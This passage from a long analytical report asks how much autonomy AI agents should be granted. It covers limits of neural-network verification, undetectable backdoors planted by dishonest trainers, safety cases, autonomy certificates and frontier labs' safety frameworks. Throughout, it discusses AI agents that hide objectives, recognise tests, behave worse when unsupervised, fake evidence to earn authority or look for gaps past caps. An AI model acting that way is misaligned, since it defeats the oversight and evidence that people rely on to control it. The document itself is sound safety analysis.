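To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for n equal to one million bits. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for that n, and output its x. The program might take 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down the number one million. It would then describe x in about 10,000 bits, although the statement implies that x has no description shorter than a million bits.

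This argument does not depend on the part about the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that "the complexity of x is greater than n" cannot be proved once n is large enough. Joining another claim to it with "and" cannot make it provable. Hasan's theorem is therefore correct, but it does not support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour of high complexity.

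If a calculation that always finishes can decide whether a command complies with a policy, a record of that calculation proves the result, however complex the input. Suppose a server log contains a million random digits, the agent's command is "restart", and the policy forbids "delete". Reading the one-word command is enough to prove that it complies. It may be impossible to prove that the log has no short description, but the company doesn't need that proof.

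Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is good advice, and gatekeepers work this way, but a fixed program still has to check the proofs. If no fixed verifier could certify complex outputs, the recommendation would fail for those outputs too.

### Why verifying a network can take so long

In principle, a verifier can settle a claim about a ReLU network by checking every combination of active and inactive units, but n units can have up to 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which allows up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations per network.

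Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, which here only requires running the network on the proposed counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a way to solve it quickly would give a way to solve every other problem in NP quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

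Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. For example, the original had not shown that any counterexample can be written with a manageable number of digits. They also proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A separate proof shows the same for networks whose weights and biases are limited to one negative number, zero and one positive number.

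The hardness comes from the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem called 3-SAT, one has a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and must find out whether some choice of true and false meets them all. If the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test this condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

A neural network can check a puzzle's m conditions by computing 1 for each condition that holds and 0 for each that doesn't, then adding the results. The total is m only if every condition holds. A few more units handle inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the network's output always stays below m therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

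Whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP. If they cannot, as complexity theorists generally expect, every verifier that always reaches a correct answer will be slow on some networks, though these may not be the networks a company uses. Katz and colleagues could prove properties of their 300-unit networks because their tool could ignore many of the units. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved quickly if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. This fits the experience that how hard a network is to verify depends more on its undecided units than on its size.

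Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little random noise to every weight does not make hard networks easy to verify, provided that NP-complete problems have no fast methods, even randomised ones. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to artificial networks with very finely tuned weights. The proof uses puzzles in which either every condition can hold or at least a tenth must fail. The gap between the corresponding network outputs grows with the number of conditions, so noise of about 1/2,000 per weight almost never changes the right answer. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

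Better AI systems may not remove this limit, because the proofs may be too long. A counterexample is short evidence that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows whether every safe network has a short proof of safety. If they all did, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. So some safe networks probably have no proof short enough for any computer to write down.

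### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results on network verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The simplest way to solve 3-SAT with n variables is to try all 2^n combinations. The hypothesis is that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a method that takes roughly 2^(n × s) steps, where s shrinks slowly towards zero as n grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by a Claude model. Both companies produced versions of their proofs in the proof language Lean.

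*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) had used the hypothesis to study networks with few inputs. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, the units divide the input space into regions on which the network is linear. The number of regions can grow as n^d, and a verifier can check them one by one. If the hypothesis had been true, the exponent would have had to grow in proportion to d for any method, so none could have done much better.

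That claim has lost its support, but Froese and colleagues also proved results that don't need the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One is that no method can keep the exponent fixed as d grows, provided that an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1] holds. The hypothesis implies this assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removes one argument for the assumption but doesn't contradict it.

| Claim about verifying ReLU networks | What it assumes | After the refutation |
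|---|---|---|
| No method is fast on every network | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Small random noise does not change this | NP-complete problems have no fast randomised methods | Stands |
| Some safe networks have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | Stands |
| The exponent must grow with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Support lost |

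A method with exponent √d, for example, is now conceivable. For 1,000 units and 100 inputs, it would reduce the number of steps from 10^300 to 10^30, which is still far too many to run.

The last claim in the table may also still be true. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. He adds that the new method yields no new results for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Network verification probably has the same difficulty, since representing each multiplication takes many true-or-false variables.

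Even for 3-SAT, the refutation brings no practical gain. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so no verifier became faster.

### Flaws that nobody can find in time

The difficulty of verification becomes more serious when someone exploits it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays another company to train a network to decide on loans. A dishonest trainer could deliver a network that scores well on every test but contains a backdoor, a planted flaw that works only for someone who has a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any application very slightly so that the network approves it. Goldwasser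 and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no efficient method can detect the backdoor.

The proofs depend on how much the bank can see. If the bank can only run the network, the result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of computer security already does. The bank could not find even one input on which the flawed network and an honestly trained one differ. If the bank also has all the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model. The proof for the random Fourier features method assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points are hard to solve. The proof for networks with a single layer of random ReLU units assumes that nobody can quickly find a sparse pattern hidden in random data. All these assumptions are unproven, and all would be false if P equalled NP.

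This also limits what a verifier can prove about clean networks. Suppose an efficient verifier never certifies a network with a backdoor. If it certified a good share of the clean networks from the same training method, its results could be used to tell the two kinds apart, which is impossible under the assumptions. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all the clean networks too.

Extra evidence from the training process could get around this. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it ran the agreed program, using random numbers that the customer supplied or that several parties generated together. This would take much more computation than the training alone, and it works only when the customer already knows which program to run, which a customer paying for expertise usually doesn't.

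The other remedies are weaker. Customers could train the network a little further to try to destroy the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive this. They could also add random noise to each input to drown out the trainer's small changes. But customers need to know how large those changes can be to choose the right amount of noise, and a trainer who expects this defence can make the changes larger.

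The proofs assume a trainer who deliberately hides something, so they do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws. A hidden objective that arose by accident would not have the same protection against detection. The result matters more if a developer lets one AI system train another, because the first system could be the dishonest trainer. It also gives the server company another reason to rely on limits outside the network.

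### What competence reveals about an agent

An agent can hide a flaw, but it cannot do certain jobs well without certain knowledge, and some theorems make this precise. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's choices alone, with a bound on the error.

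The theorem applies only if the agent sees the complete state of its surroundings and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its chance of success on every goal in the range must also be at least a set fraction of the best possible chance. If the goals take only one step, the theorem gives no useful bound on the error. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the current temperature and doesn't need to predict anything.

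*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes these conditions. The agent may see only part of its surroundings, act partly at random and do badly on some tasks, as long as it does nearly as well as possible on average. The proof treats predictions as bets. Suppose the server agent sees the same memory reading every night and has to bet on whether a restart would damage the payroll records. On half the nights, an earlier log entry shows that payroll has started, and the chance of damage is 90%. On the other half, the chance is 10%. An agent that remembers the entry can win 90% of its bets, but one that cannot tell the nights apart wins only 50%. An agent that wins 86% can be confusing the nights at most a tenth of the time.

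Here, unusually, behaviour alone establishes something about an agent's internal workings. Evaluation awareness weakens this inference less than it weakens safety tests, because an agent can hide a skill much more easily than it can fake one. The theorems also lend some support to Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that a system able to carry out complicated plans shows that accurate world models are possible. However, they guarantee that a model is accurate only about what the tasks test. When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, even excellent performance may not reveal the true rules behind what it sees.

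A world model is also not evidence that an agent's aims are safe. An agent that wants to protect the payroll records and one that wants to ruin them both need to know how a restart affects them. The recovered model describes what actions lead to, but not which outcomes the agent prefers when nobody has set it a goal. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test, so these results do not cover a hidden objective that makes no difference to the tested tasks.

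The same reasoning may be more useful in reverse. If nothing in the server agent's input or memory distinguished supervised nights from unsupervised ones, the agent could not behave worse when unsupervised, whatever its aims. This would be hard to show for current models, since many can tell a test from real use.

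## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

A company that wants to let its server agent restart machines at night will have proofs about some things, test results about others, and only an engineer's judgement about the rest. Engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case to reach one decision from such mixed evidence.

### How a safety case fits together

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument explains how the evidence supports the lowest claims, and how those support higher ones, up to a single top claim. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,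 Habli and Morgan, 2026).

Suppose an engineer now approves every web server restart, and the company wants to let the agent restart servers without waiting for approval, with an engineer reviewing the log each morning. The top claim could be that over the next three months this change will cause no outage, no data loss, and no run of needless restarts lasting more than a day. That claim might rest on seven smaller ones.

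| Claim | Support | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software lets the agent restart only web servers, never takes more than four down at once, and logs every restart | Proved | A bug in something the proof takes for granted |
| 2. The agent has no other route to the servers or the database | Proved from the permission policy | A connection missing from the formula |
| 3. A permitted restart loses no data | Tested on copies of the servers | A program nobody tested, such as payroll |
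| 4. The agent restarts a failing server in time | Tested in simulations and supervised work | Different behaviour without supervision |
| 5. The morning review catches needless restarts | Tested by planting some in old logs | An engineer too busy to read carefully |
| 6. The next three months will resemble the tests | Argued | A new model, program or attacker |
| 7. The change can do no other serious harm | Argued | A hazard nobody thought of |

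If the proofs' assumptions hold, an agent with a hidden objective could not make the first two claims false. It could search for exceptions to the third, and it could easily make the fourth false by ignoring a failing server.

### The weakest claim

The top claim needs all seven to be true, so it deserves less confidence than any one of them. If the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) did this calculation for a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which also had seven components. Being 95% confident in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer without assuming independence, because seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%.

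*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out both calculations, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. Suppose the company has 99.3% confidence in each of six claims but only 80% in the seventh, which is that it has thought of every serious hazard. Its confidence in all seven together is then about 77%. Making the other six certain would raise this only to 80%, so an afternoon spent asking colleagues what else uses the disks may increase confidence more than another year of proofs.

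A second argument can sometimes support a weak claim. If the company doubts that restarts are harmless to data, it can also copy the data before each restart. If it has a 10% doubt that restarts are harmless and a 10% doubt that the copies will work, and no common cause would make both protections fail, its doubt that the data is safe falls to 1%.

These percentages are more useful for finding weak points than for telling a manager that the agent is "95% safe". *Assurance 2.0* cites a review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, in which every method could produce implausible results. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) separates disbelief from uncertainty, which at least distinguishes a claim with evidence against it from one that nobody has examined.

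People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing others to attack it, first inside the company and then outside. They mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer partly attributed the discovery to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Feakins and colleagues' deeper complaint is that AI developers tend to write safety cases just before release, to explain why a finished system shows no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, the case begins with the design and continues until the system retires, and an engine's safety comes from its engineers' decisions rather than from surviving a test. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely justifies a decision already taken. A company that started its case early would notice that payroll shares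 a disk with the web servers and could remove the hazard by moving payroll. A company that started late would more likely look for arguments that the collision is rare.

Some risk always remains. In established practice, the case records what the company did about it, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk.

### Scales and certificates

The company also needs a way to specify how much autonomy it is granting. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), published scales grade an agent by how it performs tasks, by its own role or by its user's role. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades are useful because a single standard would be too strict for software that follows a fixed workflow, which may need little oversight, or too lax for an agent that acts independently, which may need rigorous verification.

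At Level 1 of the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At Level 2, they share the work and the user can take over any part. At Level 3, the agent leads but asks for the user's preferences. At Level 4, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action listed as requiring approval. At Level 5, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency switch.

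On this scale, the server agent is at Level 4 both before and after the proposed change, as long as it still needs approval for other important actions. The change would only remove restarts from the list of actions that need approval, so the level alone would not reflect it.

Level 6 of an older ten-level scale, quoted in VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*, is a possible halfway step. At this level, the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. The server agent could announce each restart and wait five minutes, but the wait adds no oversight at 3:47 if everyone is asleep.

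Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to record such decisions. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. This body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and other agents can then read the certificate.

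A certificate of this kind would show how much the agent involves its user, not whether the agent is safe. The level of user involvement may also be a poor measure of risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one careless click is about as risky as an agent that needs no click.

The proposed test also has a gap, because it measures how much help an agent *needs*, while a limit on autonomy concerns how much it must *ask for*. In the test, the agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers add help in stages until it succeeds often enough. A very capable agent needs no help but may still be required to ask. An outside body could establish more reliably whether the agent must ask by checking that the surrounding software holds each listed action until somebody approves it. If the list is well defined, someone could prove that the software does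 this.

### How aviation matches rigour to harm

Aviation has a working system for deciding how much evidence is enough. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst failure it could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them need checking by someone other than the author.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Independently checked |
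|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much less safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under this standard. That record excludes crashes caused by requirements that missed a hazard, such as the 737 MAX crashes.

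The server company could apply the same principle. Needlessly restarting a test machine resembles a Level D failure and deserves a few days of checks, while losing the customer database resembles a Level A failure. Barrett and colleagues note that advanced AI has no standard for how much work each level of risk requires, so each developer has to decide for itself when to stop checking.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European aviation regulator says that the effort should also depend on how far people rely on the AI (EASA, 2026). If an independent check fully verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may need no approval. By this reasoning, the company can leave the agent's network unverified where a proved filter checks every command, but only for the harms that the filter can detect.

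Neural networks fit poorly into aviation's certification system. DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and every line back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a network's weights, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway sign". *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown learned components to be compatible with the conventional process only up to Level C, for a few uses such as reading runway signs.

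Christensen and colleagues demonstrate a way around the problem for aircraft collision avoidance. The full table of correct advice for a new system, ACAS X, takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A small network can approximate the table but makes mistakes. The researchers therefore ran the network on every entry in simplified versions of the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the software would check the smaller table first and use the network only if it found nothing there. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and for horizontal manoeuvres the network and smaller table together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

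The result is correct for every entry, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger table of corrections. But checking each entry does not cover the situations between entries. The method also requires a complete list of right answers before training starts. Nobody has such a list for a server agent, and if the company had one, it would have little need for the agent.

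### Working out the decision

Once the company has estimated the risk, it can compare the expected loss with the benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, a system that passed a fairly good test had a 3.6% chance of being unsafe. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose the benefit of unsupervised restarts is 2 and the harm from an unsafe agent is 100, in the same units, and assume pessimistically that an unsafe agent always does the harm.

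| Chance that the agent is unsafe | Harm if it is | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 100 | 3.6 | Withhold |
| 3.6% | 20 | 0.7 | Grant |
| 1.2% | 100 | 1.2 | Grant |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | Withhold |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | Break even |

In the first row, the expected loss is greater than the benefit, so the company should keep approving restarts itself. In the second, permissions limit the damage the agent can do, which makes granting autonomy worthwhile even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent. The company could reach the same decision if the agent passed a second, independent test of the same quality, which would cut the chance that it is unsafe to 1.2%.

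The last two rows show why the cap is safer. If unsafe agents recognise tests and pass as often as safe ones, the test is worthless and the true chance stays at 10%. The company would then break even with the cap, but without it would be accepting an expected loss of 10 for a benefit of 2.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) turns this into a design rule. An agent may earn more authority through good performance, but only below a fixed ceiling, which limits the harm it can do even if it has faked all the evidence in its favour. This works only if that evidence cannot raise the ceiling. If each good month raised it a little, a patient agent could eventually earn any level of authority.

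The cap may fail. If there is a 10% chance that an unsafe agent finds a way past it, the average harm from such an agent rises from 20 to 28 and the expected loss from 0.7 to 1.0, which is still below the benefit. But the company should estimate that chance for an agent that is looking for gaps, since an unsafe agent may be doing so.

Comparing averages doesn't show who gains and who loses. The server company gets the benefit of 2, while much of the harm may fall on customers who had no say. Averages also fail for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the expected loss. British safety regulation instead requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", by reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more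 than they are worth. This avoids calculating with an infinite loss, but someone still has to judge when the cost is grossly more than the benefit.

### What should reopen a decision

The company made its decision about one agent, with certain tools, doing a certain job. Retraining the model changes the agent, a new tool changes what it can do, and a new use changes how much harm its mistakes can do. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to the model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then reapply, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. Khan and K S would make part of this automatic, so that a coding agent loses a level as soon as a model upgrade pushes one of its scores past a threshold. Shajari notes that the problem is worse for agents that learn while in use, because they can change without anyone deciding to update them.

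Some evidence survives a new model better than the rest.

| Evidence | After a new model | After a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the software that limits the agent | Still holds | Prove again with the tool included |
| Tests of what restarts do to the servers | Still hold for the commands tested | Still hold for the commands tested |
| Proof about the network's weights | Run the verifier again | Holds, but may not cover the tool's output |
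| Probes and other internal evidence | Fit and check again | Check on the new kinds of input |
| Tests of the agent's behaviour | Repeat | Repeat wherever the agent could use the tool |
| The agent's track record | Largely start again | Counts only for the old work |

The first two kinds of evidence still apply when the model changes because they are not about the model. But a new model may propose commands the old one never tried, so the company has to check that its server tests cover them. A company that expects to change models every few months has a strong reason to build its case on limits and tested surroundings, and to spend less on studying a network it will soon replace.

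An incident should reopen the decision even if nothing has changed. If a restart ruins the payroll records, the third claim in the company's case was false all along, and restarts should need approval again until someone has repaired the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, and how the US regulator can order corrections or ground a whole fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. Copies of an AI agent share their faults, so one customer's incident is a reason for every other customer to review how much autonomy they give the agent.

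Some schemes also let permissions expire after a set time. This catches gradual changes that nobody noticed, but as *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* points out, an agent can earn an expired permission back by repeating the behaviour that earned it the first time.

### Three standards

People who agree that autonomy should depend on evidence disagree about how strict the rule should be. The strictest rule, which Tegmark and Omohundro favour for powerful AI, requires proof before autonomy. Where a proof is possible, this rule gives the server company a clear answer about deleting the database. But it permits nothing whose safety depends on the agent's judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on dependable systems, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They would instead put simpler, well-understood software around the AI and trust the AI as little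 as possible.

In another version, the evidence required depends on how serious the possible harm is, as in aviation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse, and permissions that adjust to the current risk in fields such as healthcare. This lets the company allow restarts now and consider database changes later. But somebody has to set the grades, and a developer in a hurry can describe a serious harm as minor.

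The most permissive version expands autonomy based on an agent's track record. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a careful form of this for agents that manage scientific computing jobs. The agents may read anything relevant and edit files in the user's own work folders, but a person approves every job they submit. The developers would want evidence that agents can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before letting them do so unattended.

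In practice, users often extend autonomy with much less thought. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that people using its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's requests. New users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving from checking each step to watching for trouble, but their growing trust reflects only the failures they noticed.

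A track record is stronger evidence when there is already a reason to expect success. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that if scrutiny of the design has made engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. Without that prior confidence, n hours give only even odds on another n. With it, sixty clean nights support about 600 more instead of 60. The company can start with a small grant of autonomy and use each clean period to justify a longer one, provided that the future resembles the past. A model update breaks that condition, and so does an agent that behaves well only until it has enough authority. Shajari also points out that agents do not respond to career incentives or face penalties as employees do. Those pressures are part of why an employee's good record is reassuring.

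### Would a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Critics of the strictest standard can argue that nobody can prove a general-purpose agent safe today, so a rule requiring proof would in effect ban such agents. They can also argue that if only careful developers obey the rule, customers will go to careless ones.

The invented numbers show when the second point is right. Suppose a careful developer's agent has a 3.6% chance of being unsafe and a rival's has a 10% chance. For each customer, the net value of releasing the agent without a cap is 2 − 3.6, or −1.6, for the careful developer and 2 − 10, or −8, for the rival. If the careful developer holds back, customers who keep approving actions themselves lose nothing, but each one who switches to the rival loses 8. Holding back therefore does more harm than releasing if more than a fifth of the customers switch. But every developer can use this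 argument, since each can regard itself as the careful one. The argument also supports applying the rule to everyone, since customers would then have no careless rival to switch to.

When critics say that requiring verification amounts to a ban, the usual reply is that developers should bear the burden of proof because they profit from the system, know the most about it and are best placed to produce the evidence. This is a persuasive argument about who must make the case, but it doesn't settle how strong the case must be. A regulator could put the whole burden on developers and still accept tests for low-risk uses.

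The rule also withholds only autonomy, so an agent without a proof can still recommend restarts or wait for approval. Customers lose more when more of the agent's value comes from acting alone, and they gain more safety when the people approving its actions check them. A developer may also have options other than release or refusal. If harm is capped at 20, the careful developer's agent has a net value of about +1.3, which is better than either, although some customers may still prefer a rival's agent without the cap.

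Strictness is most justified when the harm is too large to learn from. If the benefit is 2 and the harm is one million, the chance that the agent is unsafe must be below two in a million. No realistic amount of testing can show that for an agent that may recognise tests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing for new technology when some failures are tolerable, but not for systems whose failure would be irreversible. A server company can restore a web server after a bad restart, so it can reasonably give the agent autonomy over web servers first, on modest evidence. If the company cannot restore its customer database, it should keep the agent away from the database until someone can prove that the limit protecting it holds.

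## What companies and laws require before autonomy grows

The developers of the most capable AI models face the server company's decision on a larger scale. They let their models write code, run experiments and help train the next models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who notes that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. A model that sabotaged this work could pass its flaws on to later models, and the company might have no clean copy to restore.

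### Three company frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds that concern autonomy. A model crosses one of them, the misalignment threshold, if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training and with the evidence about their safety.

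The other threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the pace, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

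In July Anthropic clarified that the doubling must be in the overall pace of progress. If AI tools only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have halved the pace, that does not count as a doubling. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and it admits that this has been difficult to define.

The policy recommends that developers of models past either threshold make a "strong argument" that the models will not cause a catastrophe. For sabotage, the argument can at first rely mainly on what the models cannot do. Later it will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, capability tests and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. A proof about restricted access would fit well into such an argument, but the policy doesn't call for one, and it doesn't define "strong".

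OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas to track. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research entirely by itself, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI says it will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

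*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little, because it doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, also has levels for accelerating and automating AI research. Other levels apply to models that understand their situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels.

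| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main research threshold | Replaces all researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Fully automates research, or cuts the time per generation to a fifth | Fully automates a team's work, or substantially accelerates progress |
| What the developer should show | A strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case that risks are manageable |
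| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

None of the three frameworks requires structural verification. They all accept an argument from mixed evidence, and the company that wants to use the model judges whether it is good enough. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

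### Promises that became weaker

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023 listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

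According to the policy, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same argument about careless rivals applied to the server company's market, where it depended on how many customers would switch. Anthropic claims only that a pause could make the world less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

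Calvin's list of criticisms includes this change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was partly meant to make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, including any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

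There had been signs that the old thresholds were hard to use. In February Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. That was sensible, because a threshold gives little protection if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

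OpenAI also relaxed its rules. Fortune (2025) reports that the company previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under its current framework, it can release a model with High capabilities if it judges the safeguards sufficient. It may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce this and to check that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

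### Asking the model to accept oversight

Anthropic also tries to train its models to support oversight. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training that explains how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. The stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it.

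The constitution says Claude may disagree and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape correction. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It expects to widen, step by step, the range of things AI systems may do on their own, but treats giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back as a much more serious decision.

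This is close to the rule that autonomy should depend on verified safety, but the constitution doesn't set a standard for how much evidence would justify each step. According to the constitution, even if Claude had good values and knew it, people would not have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI they can rightly trust given the evidence they do have. But the constitution is a statement of what Anthropic wants, and a model with a hidden objective would learn from it how a trustworthy model behaves.

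### The case that risk was low

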